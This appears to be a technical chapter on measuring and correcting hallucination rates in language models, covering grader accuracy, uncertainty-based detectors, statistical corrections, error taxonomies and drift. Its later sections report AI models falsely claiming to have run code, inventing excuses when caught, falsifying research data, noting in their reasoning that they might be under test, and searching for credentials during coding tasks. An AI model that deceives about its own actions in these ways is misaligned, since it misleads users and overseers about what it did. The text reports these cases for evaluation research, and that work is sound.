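FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits biographies into short facts and checks each one against Wikipedia. SAFE, introduced in 2024 with the LongFact questions, also works on other subjects. It rewrites vague references such as "he", drops irrelevant claims and searches the web. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims that can be verified and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret them. All three need several model calls for each answer, so VeriFastScore (2025) trained a single model to extract and check the claims in one call.

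OpenAI used a similar procedure when it tested GPT-5 on LongFact and FActScore questions. Its model o3 first listed the factual claims in each answer relevant to the question. Another instance of o3 then received the claims in batches of ten, along with the question and the full answer. It searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure.

The choice of evidence can matter more than the choice of model. Amatya and colleagues checked biographies by Llama-3.1-8B against web search results and found support for 35% of the claims in an average answer. When they used only the Wikipedia article about each person, the figure fell to 14%. The web results had supported many of the claims that now failed, so the articles probably didn't mention them. VeriScore gives unsupported and false claims the same label, so its figure is a rate of unsupported claims and a poor guide to how many are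 false.

### How often graders are right

OpenAI used a separate grader with web access for the prompts that resemble ChatGPT use. To validate it, people independently judged claims that the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to be right about errors the people had missed, but it doesn't report how often this happened. Inspecting disagreements also can't reveal errors that both the grader and the person missed.

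The 75% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing which claims people checked. In OpenAI's published comparison, the grader found errors in at most about 13% of any model's claims. If people had checked a random sample, 25% disagreement would mean that at least 12% of the sample was claims the grader had passed and people marked as false. That doesn't fit with the grader finding more errors than people did, so the sample probably contained an unusually large share of flagged or difficult claims.

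Overall agreement is a poor measure of a checker because, when false claims are rare, a checker that passes every claim will still be right most of the time. An evaluator needs to know the checker's sensitivity (the share of false claims it catches) and its specificity (the share of true claims it passes).

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate a grader's sensitivity and specificity. The grader and human raters judged GPT-4o's answers to legal questions for which the researchers had official answers. The grader caught 97% of the answers that people considered wrong (its sensitivity), but it also rejected 15% of those they considered right (a specificity of 85%), often because an answer was correct but not specific enough. It marked 37.9% of all the answers incorrect, while people marked 28.0%, so the raw error rate was about a third too high.

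Graders do best when they compare a short answer with a known correct one. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and two people graded 400 short answers. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was at least 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Gemini agreed with the people about as well on its own answers as on GPT-4o's, so it showed no sign of favoring its own. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. They mostly disagreed about answers that were partly right or hard to classify.

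The choice of grader matters more when it is less clear whether an answer is correct. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Amatya and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b as the grader, and up to a third of the verdicts changed. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three graders with two people who each labeled about 100 claims. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one person 90% of the time and the other 95%, while GPT-5.2 agreed with them 82% and 94% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast agreed least often and tended to be too lenient.

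People also disagree with one another. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), people judging whether evidence supported scientific claims agreed on 72% of them, with a kappa of only 0.30. VeriScore agreed with people on 69%, but some of this agreement may come from using the same web pages, since the people had mainly used VeriScore's search results as evidence.

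In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, two authors labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts, and they agreed on 78%. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so about a third of the claims that counted against a model had support in the evidence. Both percentages are shares of the checker's verdicts, not of the claims that are actually true or false, so they are not its sensitivity and specificity, and they would change if the share of false claims changed.

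### Detecting errors without a reference

Some methods look for signs of error without consulting any source, which can help when no evidence is available or when an evaluator is choosing which of a million conversations to check. SelfCheckGPT (2023) compares a model's repeated answers to the same question. As *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, the model first writes a main answer at temperature zero, then several more with greater randomness. The software compares each sentence of the main answer with the other answers. Facts the model has learned should recur across the answers, while invented details should vary.

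Different wording doesn't always mean a different claim, so in 2023 Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy, which compares meanings. The software groups the answers so that any two in the same group imply each other, then calculates

SE = −Σ *p<sub>k</sub>* ln *p<sub>k</sub>*

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*. Suppose a model answers five times when asked what year Marie Curie won the chemistry prize: "1911", "In 1911", "She won it in 1911", "1910" and "1913". The first three form one group, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95. It would be zero if all five answers agreed and ln 5, or 1.61, if they all differed. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum, which puts the example at 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator then chooses a threshold above which to treat the question as risky.

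If the model answers "1910" all five times, the entropy is zero. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) explains that repeated sampling works for detecting arbitrary errors, which vary from one attempt to the next, but misses errors a model makes consistently. The high-certainty errors described earlier are therefore especially hard to catch this way.

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measured how large this blind spot is. They had four models answer each question in seven datasets at least ten times. Depending on the dataset, all the answers fell into a single group for 39% to 99% of the questions on which a model hallucinated, so standard semantic entropy was zero. With GPT-5.4, the AUROC of standard semantic entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

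The 99% comes from summaries of financial texts, and the way the researchers grouped answers may explain some of it. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouped answers whose lists were similar enough. Two long summaries that differ in one figure may have nearly identical lists. A variant that uses the degree of similarity instead of sorting answers into groups scored 0.75 on GPT-5.4's summaries, compared with 0.49 for the standard version. Exact repetition is probably less common. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama model gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on a reading test.

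Token probabilities can reveal some of the errors that repeated sampling misses. A model may give "1910" every time even though it assigns that year only a modest probability. But Pawar and colleagues found that, among hallucinations whose sampled answers all fell into one group, 21% to 56%, depending on the dataset, had lower token uncertainty than a typical correct answer. For GPT-5.4, the best of the 13 methods on each dataset had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.81. No method was best on more than three of the seven datasets, so a method chosen in advance will probably do somewhat worse.

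Combining several signals usually helps. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy alone, 0.579 for consistency checks like those in SelfCheckGPT, and 0.825 for a combination of 31 signals. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) combines scores while limiting false alarms. Its method compares each new question's scores with those of questions the model reliably answers correctly. If only 19 of 999 such questions score at least as high as the new one on a signal, the new question's *p*-value for that signal is (1 + 19)/(1 + 999), or 2%. The method flags the question if any of its *p*-values is low enough, using stricter thresholds when there are more signals. This limits false alarms on questions similar to the comparison set, but doesn't guarantee what share of errors will be caught.

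A second model can detect wrong answers much better than a model's own confidence can, at least in mathematics. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, monitored solutions by the small model Mistral-7B and allowed a false-alarm rate of about 30%. A monitor that used Mistral's token probabilities caught about half of the wrong solutions, while one that used a model trained to check mathematical steps caught more than 90%. Using the second model requires extra computation at every step.

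Anyone with access to a model's internal activity can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from this activity whether a statement is false. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Azaria and Mitchell showed in 2023 that such classifiers could outperform token probabilities. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues trained probes to estimate uncertainty about meaning with much less computation than sampling many answers requires.

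Probes usually work only on the model they were trained on. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five models and tested them on a sixth, holding out each of the six models in turn. The average AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing. Their own monitor uses attention maps, which record how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. It is designed to work regardless of where in the network a useful pattern appears, and it scored 0.69 on models it had not seen. On ten other models and two new datasets it scored 0.68, while adding less than 10% to the time needed to generate an answer. Another model had labeled some of the test data, so those labels contain mistakes too.

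None of these scores is accurate enough to produce a hallucination rate by itself. They are more useful for deciding which conversations to check, for example by defining the high-risk and low-risk groups in a stratified sample.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Once an evaluator knows a checker's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the measured rate. If the true rate is *r*, the checker flags a share *r* × sensitivity correctly and a share (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity) by mistake. The measured rate is the sum of the two, and solving for *r* gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

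true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The stratified sample in the earlier example gave an error rate of 2.8% of conversations, assuming the checker made no mistakes. Suppose the checker has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 99%. The corrected rate is then (0.028 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.018 / 0.84, or 2.1%. Among 100,000 conversations, about 2,140 contain an error, and the checker catches 1,820 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 97,860, which adds 980 false alarms, so more than a third of its flags are wrong.

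If the specificity is 97% instead, the formula gives (0.028 − 0.03) / 0.82, or −0.2%, which is impossible for a true rate. A checker with this specificity would flag 3% of conversations even if none contained an error, so false alarms alone could account for the 2.8% it flagged. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a model to judge whether pairs of review comments made the same point, replaces negative estimates with zero. In hallucination testing, a zero obtained this way would not prove that the model makes no errors.

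A checker's specificity also depends on whether it is measured on single claims or whole responses. If a response contains eight true claims and the checker passes each with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, it has an 8% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Its specificity is then 99% for claims but only 92% for such responses. To reach 99% for these responses, it would have to pass almost 99.9% of true claims. An evaluator who wants to correct a response-level rate should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity on whole responses.

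These two figures are estimates from a limited number of human-checked cases. In the study of review comments, the grader correctly judged 91 of the 94 pairs that made different points, a specificity of 96.8%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 99%, which is far too wide to correct a rate of 2.8%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the confidence interval. Written for an error rate, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

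[*v* + *r*² × Se(1 − Se)/*n*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *r*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*n*<sub>2</sub>] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here *v* is the variance of the measured rate, *r* is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity. *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of human-checked cases with and without an error. Lee and colleagues write their version for accuracy instead of errors, so their sensitivity is the specificity here.

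The uncorrected rate of 2.8% had a sampling margin of 0.83 percentage points. If the sensitivity is estimated from 200 conversations with an error and the specificity from 500 without one, the corrected rate is 2.1% with a margin of 1.4 points (about 0.7% to 3.6%). Dividing by 0.84 accounts for some of the extra width, and uncertainty about the specificity accounts for nearly all the rest. Checking more conversations with errors would hardly reduce the margin, but checking 2,000 correct conversations instead of 500 would reduce it to 1.1 points. A rule that Lee and colleagues derive for dividing up the human checks would assign about nine correct conversations for each one with an error.

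### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to correct the rate is to measure the grader's average bias directly, without calculating its sensitivity or specificity. In prediction-powered inference, the grader judges a large sample, and both the grader and people judge a small one drawn at random from the same traffic. The evaluator calculates the grader's rate minus the human rate on the small sample, then subtracts that difference from the grader's rate on the large sample. If the grader's rate is 2.8% on the large sample and 3.0% on the small one, and the human rate is 2.4%, the estimate is 2.8% − (3.0% − 2.4%) = 2.2%.

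*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides the variance into two parts. One is the ordinary sampling variance of the grader's rate, and the other is the variance of the difference between grader and human verdicts, divided by the number of cases people checked. Suppose the grader judges 20,000 conversations, and the grader and people both judge another 1,000. Of those 1,000 conversations, 20 are marked as containing an error by both, 10 by the grader alone, and 4 by people alone. The table shows the resulting estimates.

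| Method | Estimated rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, 20,000 conversations | 2.8% | ±0.23 points |
| People alone, 1,000 conversations | 2.4% | ±0.95 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.2% | ±0.89 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.2% | ±0.77 points |

The grader's margin is the smallest only because it doesn't account for the grader's mistakes. Each correction makes the margin more than three times as wide, but is still more precise than the 1,000 human checks alone. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen formula when people check a random sample.

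The improvement over human checks is modest here because the grader disagrees with people on 14 conversations, while the people find only 24 errors. With a worse grader, the corrected estimate could be less precise than the human checks alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the grader less weight. Its estimate is the human rate plus λ times the difference between the grader's rates on the two samples, or 2.4% + λ × (2.8% − 3.0%) in this example. Setting λ to 1 gives 2.2%, as before, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. The evaluator chooses the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance.

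Lee and colleagues found a similar limit for the Rogan–Gladen formula. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. With the same number of human labels, none of the graders gave a more precise estimate than human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than human labels alone. Human preferences are harder to predict than many facts, so the Chatbot Arena result may understate how well the correction works for fact-checking.

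### When the correction itself is wrong

Prediction-powered inference requires the human-checked conversations to be a representative sample of ordinary traffic. If people check mostly difficult conversations, the gap between the error rate they find and the grader's may be much larger than in ordinary traffic. Lee and colleagues show that the method becomes biased when the share of errors differs between the human-checked sample and ordinary traffic. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works then, if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. This is also a strong assumption, because difficult conversations may contain errors that are harder to spot.

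Reusing the same sensitivity and specificity for different models is even riskier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied graders that judged answers to exam questions. A useful measure of a grader's quality is sensitivity + specificity − 1, the divisor in the Rogan–Gladen formula. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, this measure was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3. In one of the biology comparisons, using the same correction for both models gave high confidence that the less accurate model was the better one.

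A new model whose errors are harder to spot could appear to improve for the same reason. Suppose two models make errors in 3% of conversations, and the grader has a specificity of 99% for both but catches 85% of the old model's errors and only 50% of the new one's. The measured error rates are 3.5% and 2.5%. Correcting both with the grader's sensitivity and specificity for the old model gives 3.0% and 1.75%, so the error rate seems to have fallen by more than 40% when it hasn't changed. To avoid this, people need to check some of each model's answers.

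Both corrections also assume that human verdicts are correct. If people miss a fifth of the errors and raise no false alarms, the corrected 2.2% should be about 2.8%, which happens to be the grader's original figure. OpenAI's inspection suggests that people can miss errors, since its grader found some they had overlooked. An evaluator could have a third person settle disagreements after reading the evidence from both sides. Showing people the grader's evidence from the start is quicker, but it makes them more likely to repeat its mistakes.

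## Finding kinds of error that nobody listed in advance

Once people have confirmed a few hundred errors, an evaluator can sort them by kind. Two models with the same hallucination rate can make very different errors, which need different remedies. Counting errors against a published list of types is quick, but the list reflects the models tested to make it, and anything a new model does differently ends up under "other". Nobody had a category for calculator hacking before GPT-5.1. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI raised the number of kinds of misalignment it tracks in coding work from 6 to 11.

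### How known weaknesses fade or grow

Published research usually describes old models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published comparative studies of language models and found that the models had a median age of 474 days when the results appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the publications tested models at least a year old. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of an April 2026 journal article which found that doctoral students consistently outperformed generative AI on certain kinds of exam question, but took all its AI answers from GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

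Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, measured how quickly such results go out of date. They repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line and compared the effect in September 2026 with the original one. They called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Twenty-two findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger.

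Invented references are among the expired findings. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the citations were fake. Recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation when Queen and Zou sent them the same prompts, though some other models still do. An expired error can still occur, since a fifth of 55% would be 11%, but Turner reads the results as showing that the best models are at or near zero. Invented names of software packages and hallucinations in niche subjects have become less common but have not disappeared.

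An evaluator who relied on a list from 2023 would therefore spend much of their effort on an error that the newest models seldom make. The study can't show what should replace it, because it followed only weaknesses that researchers had already described. Developers also have the most reason to fix well-known weaknesses, so obscure ones may last longer. One of the three weaknesses that grew stronger is the tendency of models to favor their own output when they act as judges, which is a reason to check the results when a model sorts its own errors.

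### Building the list from a sample

The alternative is to start with the errors and derive the categories from them. Social scientists use this method on interviews and call it open coding. The errors should come from a random sample of conversations instead of flagged ones. If 2.8% of conversations contain an error, finding 200 such conversations means checking about 7,100. A grader can do most of the checking, but one told to look for particular errors tends to miss others, so people should read some conversations in full without a list.

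For each error, the reader writes a short note in plain words, such as "gives a statistic that isn't in the paper". *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a case that would need two notes. Illingworth asked Claude to summarize a paper he had co-written, and Claude said the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops about environmental change and did not examine memory. The summary also dated the paper to 2019 instead of 2018. Because one answer can contain several kinds of error, labeling each false claim is better than labeling each answer.

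The readers then put similar notes together and write a definition for each group, with an example and a rule for borderline cases. After that, two people label the same errors without seeing each other's labels. The share on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who label nearly everything "wrong detail" will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

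Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. To get *p*<sub>e</sub>, the evaluator multiplies the two people's shares for each label and adds up the results. Suppose both use six labels for 50%, 15%, 15%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the errors. Then *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.31, and if they agree on 80% of the errors, kappa is 0.49/0.69, or 0.71. If both had used one label for 90% of the errors and another for the remaining 10%, *p*<sub>e</sub> would be 0.82, and the same 80% agreement would be slightly worse than chance.

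The disagreements are more useful than the score because they usually involve the same few pairs of labels. If one person keeps choosing "wrong detail" where the other chooses "unsupported summary", the definitions don't distinguish the two clearly enough. The readers revise the wording and test it on new errors, since people who relabel the old ones may remember what they agreed in discussion.

### A working classification

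The table gives six kinds that can serve as a starting point.

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail | The subject is real, but a fact about it is false | Marie Curie won the chemistry prize in 1910 |
| Invented entity or source | The person, work or case does not exist | A citation to a court case that no court ever heard |
| Misattributed quotation | The named person or document never said the words | A sentence from a dissent, quoted as the court's majority opinion |
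| Unsupported summary | The supplied or cited material does not contain the claim | The 27% improvement in memory |
| False premise accepted | The question contains a mistake and the answer builds on it | An explanation of why Einstein won a Nobel Prize for relativity |
| False report | The model misstates what it did or what it received | "I ran the code and it passed", when it ran nothing |

Some errors fit two definitions. A post on the *hallucinations* page of the blog Techdirt describes a news site that quoted five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, within two months. The quotations are also false, but only because the speakers are invented. A sensible rule is to label the claim on which the others depend, so this error would be labeled an invented entity.

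Specialist subjects may need more kinds of error than the six labels cover. In Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to mistakes about cause or the order of events rather than to missing knowledge. For example, a model might correctly list a patient's drugs and symptoms but blame a rash on a drug that the patient started taking a week after the rash appeared. Under the six labels, that mistake would probably be labelled a wrong detail, the same as a misspelled name.

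### False reports of actions and missing material

Checking a model's claim that "I ran the code and it passed" requires the log of the tools the model used, because a search engine can't show whether the code ran. If the log shows that the model ran no code, the claim is false even if the code works. Similarly, an evaluator can tell whether a model read a document only if the log records which parts of the file the model received. Hetzscholdt's essay recommends that systems also show users which parts the model received. It notes that users see a refusal and complain, while an invented analysis looks like success.

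In April 2025, Transluce published conversations in which a pre-release version of o3 frequently claimed to have run code. The imaginary MacBook Pro mentioned earlier comes from these conversations. In another, a user asked for a large prime number, and o3 gave one and said it had tested the number in software. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake. The user then asked for the real prime, and o3 replied that it was lost.

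Transluce suggested several causes. Training that rewards right answers may not encourage a model to admit that it can't do something. OpenAI's software also removed a model's reasoning from the conversation before its next reply, so when a user asked how o3 had obtained a number, o3 no longer had that reasoning and wrote something plausible. Some false reports don't look like attempts to gain anything. For example, one user described o3 claiming to need a whole weekend for documents that it had read in 36 seconds. That seems closer to imitating what a person would write than to lying, so the label should record what the reply misstated and include a motive only if the model's reasoning reveals it.

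Testers can also create situations where they know the report must be false. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave models coding tasks with an obstacle they could not overcome, browsing tasks with broken tools, and the earlier questions about missing charts. The table shows the share of replies that OpenAI classed as deceptive.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
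| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Missing images | 87% | 9% |

These are large improvements, but OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on the same kinds of situation. During training, it disabled tools or made them return errors, removed content from requests, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish. The results may overstate how well the model handles problems it wasn't trained on, such as a contract missing its last ten pages. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, which includes questions with false premises and questions nobody could answer. The model abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, up from 44%.

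OpenAI ran newer versions of two of these tests on GPT-6 Astra at the highest reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements about its coding work four times as often as Astra. When search was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often. Astra clearly improved on both tests, but the ratios don't show how common the failures still are, and they can't be combined with the GPT-5 results because the tests differ. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out its usual instructions against dishonesty, so these failures should be rarer in its products.

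Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. Apollo cautions that the low rate is weak evidence of what Astra would do elsewhere, because its reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% to 51% of samples across Apollo's evaluations, depending on the effort setting.

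A falling total can also hide a kind of error that is becoming more common. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, the share with a low-severity flag for misaligned behavior fell from 19.5% for Sol to 13.6% for Astra. Flags for deception and concealed uncertainty became rarer, but flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more frequent.

### Kinds that the sample missed

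The Good–Turing method, which the section on training applied to birthdays, can also estimate what share of errors belong to kinds that nobody has seen yet. Suppose 200 confirmed errors fall into 30 kinds, 14 of which appear only once. Then about 14/200, or 7%, of further errors will be of a new kind. For the service in the earlier example, which has 28,000 errors a week, that is about 2,000 errors a week.

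With *n* errors, *f*<sub>1</sub> kinds seen once and *f*<sub>2</sub> seen twice, the statistician Warren Esty's 1983 formula gives a 95% margin of

1.96 × √[*f*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*) + 2*f*<sub>2</sub>] / *n*

In the example this is 4.9 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 12%. A separate formula by Anne Chao, *f*<sub>1</sub>(*f*<sub>1</sub> − 1) / [2(*f*<sub>2</sub> + 1)], gives a rough minimum for the number of unseen kinds. In the example that is 14 × 13 / 14 = 13 kinds beyond the 30 on the list.

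These estimates depend on how finely the readers divide the errors. Someone who treats wrong birth years and wrong death years as separate kinds will have more kinds that appear only once. With only the six broad labels in the table, every kind would probably appear several times, and the formula would give zero. Readers therefore do best to use the narrower groups from the first reading and settle their definitions before counting. The estimate also applies only to the same model and the same sort of traffic, because a new model can produce kinds of error that no sample from the old one could have contained.

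Good–Turing does not cover errors that were in the sample but that reviewers missed. To estimate those, two reviewers can search the same conversations separately and compare their lists, using the capture–recapture method described earlier for court cases. If one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24, or 50. Together they found 46, so they both missed about four. The overlap also gives each reviewer's sensitivity. The first found 24 of the second's 30 errors (80%), and the second found 24 of the first's 40 (60%).

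The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently, that every error on their lists is real, and that they can tell when they have found the same one. It also assumes that the errors one reviewer misses are no harder for the other to find, which is rarely true. Suppose the conversations contain 40 easy errors, of which each reviewer finds 90%, and 20 hard ones, of which each finds 20%. On average each reviewer finds 40 errors and about 33 are on both lists, so the estimated total is about 48 when the true total is 60. Together the reviewers have found about 47, so they would conclude that they had missed one or two errors when they had missed about 13.

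Errors that are hard to detect often belong to particular kinds, so counts of detected errors understate how common those kinds are. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports tests in which GPT-5, searching legal databases and the web, caught 100% of nonexistent citations but only 82.6% of misquotations and 84.0% of misrepresentations of what a source said. If such a checker correctly flagged 50 nonexistent citations and 50 misquotations, the true numbers would be about 50 and 61. An evaluator should therefore measure what share of each common kind the checker catches before deciding which kind is most frequent.

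### Weighting errors by harm

A rare kind of error may need fixing before a common one if it does more harm. In a survey of 70 clinicians by Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 84.7% considered medical hallucinations capable of harming patients. A wrong year in a pub quiz, by contrast, is harmless. One way to account for this difference is to weight each error by its likely harm and add up the weights for each kind. The numbers below are invented.

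| Error | Number in sample | Weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor wrong detail | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| False report of a software test | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| Wrong drug dose | 2 | 100 | 200 |

The two wrong doses now count for more than the 120 minor details. That may be right, but it makes the total very unstable. If samples of this size contain two wrong doses on average, more than one in four will contain either none or at least four. The total would then be 270 or less, or 670 or more, instead of 470, even though the model had not changed. Sampling medical conversations more heavily, and weighting them by their share of traffic, reduces this problem.

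An error's weight should depend on the request as well as the kind of error, since a wrong date matters more in a visa application than in a quiz. It should also reflect how likely the user is to notice the error, since someone falsely told that all the software tests passed may have no reason to check until the program fails. People will disagree about how many wrong dates are as bad as one wrong dose, so the evaluator should fix the weights before comparing models and publish the unweighted counts alongside the weighted total. If a modest change in the weights reverses the ranking of two models, the ranking depends more on the choice of weights than on the models' errors.

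## Repeating the measurement and acting on the result

A hallucination rate applies to one version of a product over one period. Developers update models under the same product name and change system prompts, search tools and the rules for choosing which model answers. Events can also make a correct answer false, and users can start using the product for new tasks. In the earlier example, if requests for references or case law grew from 5% to 10% of conversations, the overall rate would rise from 2.8% to 3.6% even if the model stayed the same.

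The best-known early evidence of such drift came in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In their first draft, its accuracy at saying whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Critics pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that had merely switched to answering "not prime" would seem to have lost nearly all its ability. On a revised test in which half the numbers were not prime, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, so the model had changed, but the first test had greatly exaggerated the decline.

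### The same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, now tracks chatbots through daily repetition. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which appeared in October 2026, its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand, with benchmark answers for comparison, on five criteria:

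- factuality, which includes avoiding hallucination
- transparency about sources and uncertainty
- timeliness
- consistency, both over time and between different wordings of a question
- civic responsibility, meaning balance on democratically important questions and not amplifying misinformation

Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* gives the number of models as five. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, which appears to describe the same report, lists them as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

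The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claim behind some of the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several presented rules for one part of the UK as though they applied everywhere. Full Fact also found that some models attributed claims to sources more openly than others, and it found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a case where one model abandoned a coherent answer.

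Repeating a test daily can catch errors that a single test would probably miss. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on 10% of days, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the problem, while 70 daily tests would find about seven errors. If those seven errors are scattered over the ten weeks, they suggest ordinary randomness, but seven in a row suggest that the model, its search results or the facts changed. The chance of seven randomly placed errors falling on consecutive days is about one in 19 million.

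However, like the broadcasters' study, the benchmark collects many answers to a small number of questions. It is good evidence of whether answers to those 22 questions are stable, but weak evidence of how often a chatbot is wrong about British public life in general. The five criteria also cannot be combined into a hallucination rate, because a poorly sourced answer may be true.

An earlier Full Fact trial tested whether publishing a correction changes what chatbots write. From February 2026, reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about a claim just before publishing a fact check on it, and again afterward. They identified 39 major errors in the first five months. Every model that had mistaken a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window for a real one answered correctly after the fact check appeared. But two Gemini models continued to describe an AI-generated image of Earth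 as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used their developer interfaces instead of the consumer apps. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the images or videos themselves. These are fair criticisms if the results are meant to describe what app users see. Google also reported that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. But Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the website could have drawn on published fact checks, so the result doesn't show what users would have read when the claims were new.

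### Telling a change from noise

To compare two versions of a model, an evaluator should give both the same questions, with the same settings and grader, in the same week. If the old version is no longer available, the evaluator can regrade its stored answers. Regrading controls for changes in the grader, but not for changes in search results since the old version produced those answers.

Using the same questions also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose two models each answer 2,000 questions. Both get 30 wrong, the old model alone gets another 40 wrong, and the new model alone gets another 20 wrong. The error rates are 3.5% and 2.5%. Only the 60 questions on which the models differ affect the margin for the difference, which is

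1.96 × √[60 − (40 − 20)²/2,000] / 2,000 = 0.76 percentage points

Chance would therefore not easily explain the one-point improvement. If each model had answered a separate set of 2,000 questions, the margin of error would have been 1.06 points, and the same improvement could have been due to chance.

A fixed set of questions gradually becomes less like current use, and developers may train on it, so the evaluator also needs a fresh sample of conversations each week. If the error rate rises in the fresh sample but not on the fixed questions, the likely cause is a change in what users ask. The evaluator can also regrade old answers that people have already checked, to see whether the grader has changed.

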